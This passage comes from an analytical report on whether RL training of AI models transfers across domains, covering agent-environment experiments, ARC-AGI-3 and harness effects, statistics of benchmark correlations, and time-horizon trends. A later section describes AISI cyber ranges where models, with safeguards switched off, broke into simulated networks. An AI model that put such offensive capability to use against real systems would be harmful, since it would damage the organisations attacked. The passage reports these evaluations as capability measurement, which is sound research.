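| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
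| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

Training helped agents much more with harder tasks in the same environment than with tasks in unfamiliar environments. Agents gained 41 points on average in the environment they trained in and 3.4 points elsewhere. An agent that practised only the easy WebShop tasks improved by 60 points on the hard ones.

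Habits learned in one environment can help or hurt an agent in another. Training to answer questions with a search engine improved the agent's online shopping more than its question answering. Before the training, it pasted the customer's whole request into the shop's search box, and afterwards it searched for the important details. Training in BabyAI lowered the agent's success rate in the shop from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the permitted actions at every step, and according to Xi and colleagues, the agent came to depend on that list, which the shop doesn't provide.

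Training in a second environment did not reliably fix this. An agent trained in TextCraft succeeded in 38.3% of shopping tasks, but its success rate fell to 23.0% after further training in BabyAI. If training in some environments creates bad habits, a developer can't assume that every environment it adds will broaden its model's abilities.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct example runs, then trained it by RL in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. Success rates fell in all 12 combinations. For example, training on ALFWorld's household tasks reduced success in WebShop's online shop from 38.3% to 30.5%, whereas Xi and colleagues had found that the same household training raised success there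 by 5.7 points. Whether training in one domain helps or hurts performance in another therefore depends on the model and the training method as well as on the pair of domains.

Liu and colleagues found a simple way to limit the damage. In half of the attempts, they added irrelevant details to the agent's observations, such as the colour of a wall, so that it had to learn to pick out what mattered. After shopping practice, the average success rate in the other three environments was 17.7% with the added details and 13.3% without them. It had been 18.0% before any RL, so the details preserved the model's existing abilities but did not produce new ones.

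Agents trained on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, lost less of their ability in other domains than agents trained on realistic chores. The researchers think that how much information an agent must process and how far ahead it must plan matter more than realism. They consider this only indicative because they compared just four environments.

Seeing example runs before RL also affected the results. The examples covered shopping, chores and laboratory work, but not Sokoban. RL on Sokoban reduced the success rate in shopping by 56% in a model that had not seen the examples, and by only 11% in one that had. After RL on shopping, success in Sokoban rose by 2% without the examples and fell by 36% with them. Previous exposure can therefore be mistaken for generalisation when it only makes old skills harder to erase. Narrow preparation may also make performance more likely to fall in domains it does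 not cover.

### Adding more environments

The broad-transfer view depends on variety, so poor results from a single environment don't refute it. In the largest test of variety, *Agent-World* (2026) compared models trained in 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments. The average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Web search improved from 7% to 47%, and work with databases from 4.8% to 19.9%. Most of the gain came from the first 500 environments, but scores kept rising after that.

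*EnvFactory* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Their scores rose more when the number of environments went from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. This is weak evidence of diminishing returns, because the second step added only ten environments. A survey by Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, also names the shrinking benefit of each additional environment as a central challenge.

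More environments usually bring more tasks, so these curves combine the effects of variety and of having more tasks. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) separates the two somewhat better. It compares Llama-3.1-8B trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with the same model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds. The second model did better on two mathematics tests, despite training on fewer problems. Variety is a plausible explanation, but the real and synthetic problems may have differed in other ways, such as difficulty.

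The tests in *Agent-World* and *EnvFactory* all involve using software tools, as the training did, so they don't show how far the skills transfer to other kinds of work. *AutoForge* (2025) made sure that none of the tools in one of its tests had appeared in its training data, and its model, Qwen3-Thinking-30B-A3B, still improved. Memorising the tools can't explain that improvement, but using unfamiliar tools is still closer to the training than a different subject such as chemistry would be.

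DeepSeek made a related comparison with a much larger model. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an AI agent built 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks that were hard to solve but easy to check. One task was to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, with a meal budget that depended on the hotel's price. RL on these tasks alone substantially improved results on three tests of tool use in environments the model had not trained in. An experimental model that DeepSeek trained with RL only on coding and search did not improve on those tests.

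Supporters of either view can cite this result. Training on synthetic office tasks helped with unfamiliar tools, which suggests that variety works. But training on coding and search, the domains in which developers have the most tasks, didn't improve other tool use, which improved only after DeepSeek built environments for it. The comparison is imperfect because the coding-and-search model was a separate model. Still, it is strong evidence that the gains from extensive RL in popular domains don't automatically spread to neighbouring ones. DeepSeek's method of automatically constructing tasks is also reusable, and it could make new domains easier to train for even if nothing transferred between them.

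One of Barber and Denain's interviewees, a researcher at a newer AI company, recommended choosing tasks that resemble one another and draw on common skills. This advice makes sense if training in one domain improves performance mainly in similar domains. A developer would then want a series of related domains, each similar enough to the previous one to benefit from training on it. If training also improved performance in very different domains, the choice of domains would matter much less.

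### From small models to the frontier

Most of these experiments used models with 1.7 to 35 billion weights, and several used models from 2024. Leading companies train much larger models on far more tasks, so their results could be better or worse.

There is some evidence that larger models benefit more. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) gave four Qwen 3.5 models RL in 100 synthetic environments and tested them on command-line tasks. The gain rose steadily with size, from 6.8 points for the model with 4 billion weights to 9.2 for the one with 35 billion. The largest model gained only 3.7 points on SWE-bench Verified, but it started at 73.4% and had less room to improve. It eliminated about 14% of its previous failures there, compared with 15% on the main command-line test. *EnvScaler* (2026) suggests that small models benefit less because unreliable rewards mislead them more easily, and because the strategies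 they learn are poorer and work less well in unfamiliar environments.

Larger models did not always improve more in unfamiliar environments. In the experiment by Xi and colleagues, the average gain there was 3.3 points for the model with 3 billion weights and 3.4 for the one with 7 billion. Both models are small, so the comparison is weak evidence about models a hundred times larger.

Leading models already check their work and use tools, so they have fewer general habits to learn from training in one more domain. But they also know more from pretraining, which leaves more for RL to bring out. The losses that Liu and colleagues measured may be less of a problem for a company that trains on everything at once, since the Guru mixture and joint training across Xi and colleagues' five environments both worked well. Experiments on small models are therefore useful for identifying how transfer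 works, but they are a poor guide to how much of it a leading company will see.

### Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models can improve in areas where they have not practised. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar interactive games that players must work out by trial and error, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best model scored 0.5% around the time of the March 2026 release. Its later reports *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) give scores of 30.2% for Anthropic's model in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's in September.

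How to interpret this rise depends on what the models practised. The foundation does not publish the games it uses for these scores, which makes them hard to memorise. But a developer can build games in the same style, and these are much cheaper to build than a simulated hospital because a program can check whether the player has won. Readers can't tell from public scores whether OpenAI or Anthropic did this, and developers rarely disclose enough about their training environments to settle the question.

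Researchers do train models on the benchmark's predecessors. Guru's logic problems include puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, along with a larger set of synthetic puzzles of the same type. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that training in other domains had almost no effect on ARC-AGI scores, and even their models trained on ARC-style puzzles scored only 3.3% and 7.6%. Those puzzles don't involve interaction, and the models were much smaller than GPT-6 Astra, so the result shows only that training on similar puzzles is not unusual and doesn't guarantee a high score.

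Games may also be unusually good targets for transfer. In the experiments by Xi and colleagues, skills carried over most easily to TextCraft and BabyAI, which require little background knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 games also require little, so a model could learn in many other environments to explore, form a guess and test it, and then apply those habits to a new game.

The foundation published a second result for GPT-6 Astra, 99.9%, on the same day. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, carries out its moves and manages the record of earlier steps. The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which does not depend on the model's developer. The foundation treats this score as the one to compare with other models' scores. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text it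 can take into account at one time.

OpenAI's model was the same in both tests, so additional training does not explain the 37-point gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. Better management of the record of earlier moves could plausibly turn many failures into successes, because a player who forgets what a button did must work it out again. Comparing 99.9% with the 0.5% from March would wrongly credit the model with an improvement in the software around it. But 62.7% may understate what the model can do with the memory features it normally uses.

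The scores fit several explanations, which favour different views:

| If this is the explanation | It favours |
|---|---|
| Developers trained their models on many similar games | The domain-by-domain view, since the score rose where someone built the tasks |
| Models practised varied tasks but no similar games | The broad-transfer view, since general habits carried over |
| OpenAI's harness only helps the model remember | Neither view on training, since better software made existing ability usable |
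| OpenAI trained its model to use these memory features during long tasks of other kinds | The broad-transfer view, if the skill then carried over to unfamiliar games |
| OpenAI developed or tuned the features on similar games | The domain-by-domain view, with the special effort partly in the software |

The steady-trend view is compatible with every row because it concerns only the overall pace. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% shows that current methods can produce strong play in these games, though the models may have practised something similar first.

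## What correlations between benchmark scores can show

A single benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3 can't settle how far training carries over, but comparing scores across many benchmarks might reveal more. If models that do well in mathematics nearly always do well in coding and science too, one ability may explain all three results. The ECI relies on this idea, and several researchers have analysed benchmark scores to see how well it holds.

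### One ability per model

The ECI uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, an S-shaped curve predicts each score from the model's ability C and the benchmark's difficulty D and slope α:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes with ability around that point. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points.

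Abilities, difficulties and slopes all come from the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and chose the values that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each quantity. Neither version uses release dates, so the index doesn't assume that models improve over time.

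A residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. Suppose there are three benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A specialised model performs like a typical model with an index of 160 in coding, but like one with an index of 140 in mathematics and chemistry. The single ability that fits its scores best is about 147, which predicts 42% on every benchmark:

| Benchmark | Actual score | Predicted score | Residual |
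|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 73% | 42% | +31 |
| Mathematics | 27% | 42% | −15 |
| Chemistry | 27% | 42% | −15 |

A model that scored 42% on all three would have the same index and no residuals. The ability estimate is fitted to all of the model's scores, so one score well above its prediction forces others below theirs. The negative residuals therefore don't mean that coding practice harmed the model's mathematics.

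*A Rosetta Stone* found that the single ability predicted most scores well. The average R² was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. *A Rosetta Stone* treats these differences as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

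### The Claude component

Principal component analysis can detect such patterns in all the scores at once. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation.

Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half of the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar. Among the main benchmarks, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A model that scores highly on this component therefore does well on most of the benchmarks.

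Burnham compared the size of each component with those in random data of the same shape. The second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. The second component's largest positive weights were on simulated office work, operating a computer and the factory-building game Factorio. Its weights were negative on understanding videos, predicting physical events from images, and the hardest FrontierMath problems. A colleague recognised the profile as Claude's. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham called it "Claudiness".

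He considers this only slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding by AI agents without investing similarly in advanced mathematics, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. He suggests that developers' spending on specialised data might be stronger evidence, though they could spend this money even if RL transfers very well.

The contrast between office work and mathematics doesn't show that one comes at the expense of the other, because when every weight in the first component is positive, any component uncorrelated with it must have both positive and negative weights. The clustering of one company's models at one end is more informative, but those five models share data and methods, so they aren't independent cases.

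### Two unrelated abilities that rise together

Epoch AI also compared how benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. One passage in Epoch AI's account swaps these last two medians, but only the order given here fits its conclusion that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.

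The small difference between 0.79 and 0.68 seems to favour the deep world. However, scores can also correlate strongly because all developers improve their models every year. Suppose developers release a batch of models once a year, and each model has a coding ability and a chemistry ability that are completely unrelated. Developers raise the average of each ability by 10 points a year. Within a batch, models vary around both averages independently, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between the two abilities is then:

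correlation = variance between years ÷ (variance between years + variance within a year)

| Yearly batches included | Correlation between coding and chemistry |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.94 |

With five batches, a single component would capture about 94% of the variance in the two abilities, although neither affects the other. Three batches give a correlation of 0.73, which matches Epoch AI's median by coincidence, but the example shows that a correlation of this size can arise without any transfer.

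Epoch AI warns about this effect. METR's time-horizon results cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. The same problem affects a result in *A Rosetta Stone*, which found that a model's ability predicted the logarithm of its time horizon with an R² of 0.85 across models that were also released over several years.

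Some of Epoch AI's correlations may also be high by chance, since a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common to be included. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median over many pairs is more reliable than any single correlation, but the pairs share benchmarks and models, so they are not independent tests.

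### Comparing models of the same age

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of release dates. He analysed 19 models with scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. The first component captured 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and repeated the analysis on each model's distance from that line. The first component still captured 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71.

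To interpret these percentages, suppose that every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r. The first component's share of the variance is then:

share = r + (1 − r) ÷ K

If the five benchmarks were unrelated, the share would be 20%, so 77% is large. Models that are strong on one of these benchmarks tend to be strong on the others, even compared with models released around the same time. The constructed example, in which two abilities vary completely independently among models of the same age, is therefore an unrealistic extreme.

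This still doesn't establish that training in one domain improves another. A richer developer can buy better data for both coding and chemistry and train a larger model, either of which could raise scores in both domains. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in scores from an open leaderboard appeared to be largely a proxy for model size. His statistical model, which separated size from ability, predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws.

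*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and linked about 40% of the variation in scores to model size. The structure that fitted best had one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. But a structure with unrelated factors and no general one distinguished right from wrong answers in held-out data just as well. A general factor helps to explain why benchmarks correlate, but it leaves out plenty of the information in the scores.

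Benchmark scores can also correlate because the benchmarks require some of the same skills. Suppose two tests each depend on 100 small, independent skills, and they share 70 of them. If every skill matters equally, the scores will have a correlation of 0.7 even if there is no general ability. In AI, the shared skills might include following instructions and using long documents. Practising those skills for one test would help with the other, but not with work that requires different skills. Psychologists have used this argument against a single factor of human intelligence since 1916.

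A low correlation would be ambiguous too. In a deep world where all leading developers have almost the same general ability, most of the remaining differences between their models' scores would be noise. If general ability varied with a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise on each benchmark had a standard deviation of 5, the correlation between benchmarks would be only 0.14, even if training transferred perfectly.

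Krakauer argues that models have become more specialised. The first component captured 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. He rules out release dates as the cause because there is almost no trend within a six-month period. However, the earlier period lasted about a year, which gave general improvement more time to raise the correlations, so some of the decline could come from the later period being shorter. Seven models is also a very small sample. The first component captured 64% of the variance in a later group tested on four benchmarks, but that group contained only four models.

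He also finds that most correlations become negative after he removes the first component, and he interprets this as a trade-off between abilities. The average remaining correlation was −0.24. But removing a component that weights five benchmarks nearly equally makes each model's remaining scores add up to almost zero. If those scores vary by about the same amount on each benchmark, their average correlation has to be about −0.25, whether or not there is a trade-off. Some individual correlations could still reflect real groupings, such as the positive one that remained between difficult mathematics and science questions.

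### Four abilities and human baselines

A single underlying ability explains scores much less well when people are compared with models on the same tests. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on GPQA, while many models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI. No single scale can therefore rank people and models correctly on both benchmarks.

An extension of the ECI published in 2026 therefore gives every test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and a test-taker's score depends on the weighted sum minus the benchmark's difficulty. Strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. The test-takers include nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

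| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Leading models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, chemistry and biology questions | Probably above all human groups |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-bench Pro, remote freelance work | Near skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | Early reading and science tests | Unclear, since nobody tested leading models |

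This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single ability did. But its data include people and several benchmarks that people find easy, so some of the improvement comes from differences between people and AI systems. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence that AI models have four distinct profiles.

The result also depends on assumptions, because only 6% of the possible scores were available. Without them, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at every ability, and that a new model in a family probably improves on the previous one. All runs then produced the same four abilities, although four out of ten placed the human groups differently. Because of the assumption about model families, the resulting scores can't be independent evidence that a developer's models improve at everything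 together.

### Missing scores and the choice of tests

Missing scores can hide specialisation. If the specialised model in the first example had taken only coding tests, its index would be 160 and it would have no residuals. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, but four coding scores would satisfy that rule. In *A Rosetta Stone*, about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. Burnham estimated missing scores from the five most similar models, which probably made unusual models look more typical than they are.

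Scores aren't missing at random either, because developers can publish only the results that make their models look best. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they favour the developer.

The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks. If Epoch AI added a duplicate coding benchmark to the first example, the specialised model's index would rise from 147 to 150 and its coding residual would fall from +31 to +23, even though the model hadn't changed. *A Rosetta Stone* acknowledges that its benchmarks probably over-represent mathematics and reasoning. High correlations among them therefore don't establish that progress in chemistry laboratories or bookkeeping keeps up with progress in those areas.

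Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the scores correlate with general ability. But outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model, and ARC-AGI-3 has the same problem. He also suspects that people pay more attention to benchmarks on which leading models do badly, so a collection of surprising failures could be misleading.

Contamination happens when a benchmark's questions appear in a model's training data. If the coding answers in the first example had leaked, the residual of +31 would look just like specialisation. Training towards many popular tests at once has the opposite effect, because it raises scores together and makes a general ability look stronger. Kearns treats both as problems of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its makers intended. He cites studies in which changing the names in arithmetic problems substantially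 altered models' scores, which shouldn't happen if the test measures only mathematical ability.

A large collection of models can contain far less independent evidence than its size suggests. Many of the 4,000 entries that Hardy and colleagues analysed were modified or compressed versions of a few base models. Information about who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the type of architecture did. Some questions also remained correlated after the team accounted for the assumed abilities, so a long benchmark may measure fewer separate things than its length implies.

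### Residuals within one generation

Residuals among models released within a few months of each other are more informative than correlations across years. Raw residuals are hard to compare, because the same difference in ability changes scores more on a steep benchmark than on a shallow one. It is better to convert each score into index points:

residual in index points = D + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α − C

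For the specialised model, this gives +13 in coding and −7 in each of the other domains. The standard deviation across the three domains, about 9 points, can measure how uneven the model is. A model with equal ability in every domain would have a standard deviation of zero, apart from noise.

The noise can be considerable. On a benchmark with 200 questions and a slope of 0.1, the standard error is about 1.4 index points for a model that scores 50% and about 3.2 points for one that scores 95%. The curve is so flat near the top that a few lucky answers imply a large difference in ability. Spread could therefore seem to grow just because models were approaching the top of old benchmarks. A fair comparison between generations needs scores in the middle of the range and several benchmarks in each domain.

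Residuals are most useful when somebody knows which data a developer bought. Suppose a model has an index of 150 in coding, mathematics and chemistry, and its developer then buys chemistry data that raise its chemistry ability by 10 points:

| Transfer to other domains | Coding | Mathematics | Chemistry | Overall index | Chemistry residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 150 | 160 | 153 | +7 |
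| Half | 155 | 155 | 160 | 157 | +3 |
| Full | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 0 |

The gains of rivals that released models at the same time without buying chemistry data would show how much improvement to expect without it. If the domain-by-domain view is right, residuals should be positive where a developer bought data, and spread should stay wide as long as developers buy different data. If the broad-transfer view is right, spread should narrow as developers add more environments, even in domains that only some of them cover. The steady-trend view is compatible with either outcome.

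A narrowing spread would not by itself show strong transfer, since it could also result from developers buying the same data or training on one another's output. A widening spread is harder to reconcile with strong transfer, if noise and contamination don't explain it. Krakauer's results suggest that the spread may have widened during 2024, but they don't link the change to what developers bought.

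Residuals also miss gaps shared by all developers. Suppose every developer's models improve from 20% to 80% in coding and from 20% to 50% in bookkeeping, but stay at 20% in chemistry. A single ability can fit these scores to within about two points, with a steep curve for coding, a shallower one for bookkeeping and an almost flat one for chemistry. The residuals would be tiny even though progress was very uneven. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* has a similar limitation. Its separate indexes for mathematics and software can reveal a sudden jump or one company's strength, but they can't show whether one domain has been advancing faster than another for years, because Epoch AI scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

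## Whether domains advance at different rates and in jumps

Time horizons measure every domain in the same unit, hours of skilled work, so they can make gaps between domains visible that Epoch AI's separate indexes don't show. METR's regular measurements come mostly from software, so in July 2025 it used existing public benchmark scores to estimate time horizons for other kinds of work.

### Time horizons beyond software

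Each of the nine benchmarks in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) has some estimate of how long its tasks take people. METR assumed that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by a fixed factor. It could estimate this factor for benchmarks that report easy and hard tasks separately. For the others, it used the average from its own software tests, about 1.8. With that factor, a model with a 100-minute time horizon completes 35% of 200-minute tasks and 23% of 400-minute tasks.

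In early 2025, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, contest mathematics and software, and these were doubling every two to six months. Time horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. The time horizon of Tesla's driving software doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

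The driving figure is the least comparable. METR took it from a website that collects data on how far Tesla drivers travel between interventions, and converted distance into time at assumed speeds. It covers only Tesla, and METR thinks Waymo's cars are probably far ahead. Video was even harder to include, because a video's length barely predicts how difficult the questions about it are. One Gemini model correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

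AI systems were much worse at using computers than the apparent difficulty of the tasks would suggest. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* notes that people complete about 73% of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best systems in 2025 completed a little over 40%. The benchmark's creators found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three-quarters of the failures they sampled. If inaccurate clicking causes that many failures, fixing it could raise the score abruptly. METR doubts that clicking fully explains the poor results, since agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can read the structure of a web page instead of looking at a picture of it.

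METR also explains why its sample may make AI look better than it is. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train on similar ones, and people may often build benchmarks for work that AI is about to get better at. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, barely appear in the sample. Computer use was the only domain with short time horizons, so METR couldn't tell whether weak domains usually catch up or stagnate.

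### Gaps in level and gaps in rate

A domain can be far behind and still advance as fast as the leaders. The following illustration uses METR's approximate doubling times with invented starting points:

| Domain | Doubling time | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 4 months | 100 minutes | 13 hours | 107 hours |
| Computer use | 4 months | 2 minutes | 16 minutes | 2.1 hours |
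| A slow domain | 20 months | 100 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.8 hours |

Software's time horizon stays 50 times as long as that of computer use throughout. The difference in hours grows enormously, but computer use reaches any given time horizon about 23 months after software does, so the gap is one of level. The slow domain, by contrast, starts level with software and falls behind by a factor of 28 in two years. Only this second kind of gap, a difference in rate, is the uneven progress that matters for the domain-by-domain view.

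*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows how a performance gap between domains can persist while a model steadily improves. Gans compares the model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, and the model guesses its way across the spans between them. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, doubling the number of pylons shortens them to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge is safer everywhere, but the long spans are still four times as long as the short ones. Gans assumes that pylons become denser at the same rate everywhere, whereas a developer who buys data for one domain adds pylons only there. Adding three pylons to an 8-metre span divides it into four 2-metre spans, the same length as the original short ones.

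Such gaps exist within domains too. On software tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. "Software" may therefore be too broad a category for deciding which training data and environments a developer needs to buy.

*Think Fast* (2026) measures time horizons when models must answer without chain of thought, the written reasoning they normally produce first. Doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days between categories of task, so time horizons grew by a factor of 2.8 a year in the fastest category and 1.9 in the slowest. These differences are suggestive at best because several categories contain few benchmarks. Even the overall doubling time is uncertain, with a range of 155 to 612 days when longer agent tasks are added. Leaving out written reasoning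 may also remove much of what models learn from RL, so the result could reflect pretraining more than bespoke data.

Errors in the human completion times also affect comparisons between domains. For *FrontierFinance* (2026), a finance professional estimated that the tasks would take 12.5 hours on average, but the analysts who did them took more than 18 hours on average, with individual times from 6.5 to 35. If every estimate in a domain were too low by this factor, correcting them would raise the time horizon by 44%, or about two months of progress at a four-month doubling time, without changing the measured rate of progress. If the estimates are further off for long tasks than for short ones, the measured rate is wrong too.

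### Software and cybersecurity

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) measures the recent acceleration in METR's time horizons by comparing eight leading models from the era of coding agents with the trend fitted to their predecessors. All eight exceeded that trend, by a median factor of 3.6, or nearly two extra doublings. This could mean a single jump or a steeper trend. After a jump, newer models would stay about 3.6 times above the old trend, whereas on a steeper trend the ratio would keep growing. The choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may also have contributed.

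In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether they mark an isolated break or a new, faster trend.

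The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. For software, AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's data at the same success rate, so neither field is clearly advancing faster. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because METR's tests include some cybersecurity.

It is hard to tell how far the two newer models exceeded the trend. Only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. AISI can calculate a time horizon only by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because success rates are too high without the limit.

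AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. A newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview completed a range called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally good models that each succeed about half the time would differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of comparisons. But the newer checkpoint does show that ability can rise noticeably between releases, so an apparent jump may come partly from comparing only publicly released versions.

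The most dramatic result came in December 2026, on a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI intended. These conditions make the result a poor guide to attacks on real companies, but they matter less for comparing the models, provided that they were the same for all three.

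### How tests create false jumps

A rise from no successes to nothing but successes looks like a leap in ability, but Zero Energy is an all-or-nothing test, and such tests exaggerate. Suppose an attack takes 32 successive steps, the number in The Last Ones, and an agent's chance of failure compounds as in Sourbut's model:

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
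| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

AISI reports both partial progress and full completion for The Last Ones. From the first row to the last, the average number of steps completed roughly triples, while the share of completed runs grows more than twentyfold. The two measures can therefore give very different impressions of the same improvement, and a comparison that switches between them is unreliable.

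All-or-nothing scores also miss progress once a model succeeds in every run. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but Help Net Security reports that the median run fell from 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, a 61% drop in cost.

Ordinary percentage scores produce a milder version of the same effect, because they follow an S-shaped curve. In the next illustration, ability in two domains starts equal and rises by the same amount every six months, but the second domain has a harder test:

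| Time | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 50% | 2% |
| 12 months | 88% | 12% |
| 18 months | 98% | 50% |
| 24 months | 99.8% | 88% |

Both domains advanced steadily at the same rate, but an observer would conclude that the first improved quickly and then stalled, while the second made no progress for six months and then improved rapidly.

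On FrontierMath, such effects combine with a changed test. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on its hardest tier rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In between, Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. A model can't earn credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong, so the corrections could account for some of the rise. But even if 42% of the original tier had been impossible to score on, the 5% would have been only about 9% of the sound problems, so most of the rise must be real.

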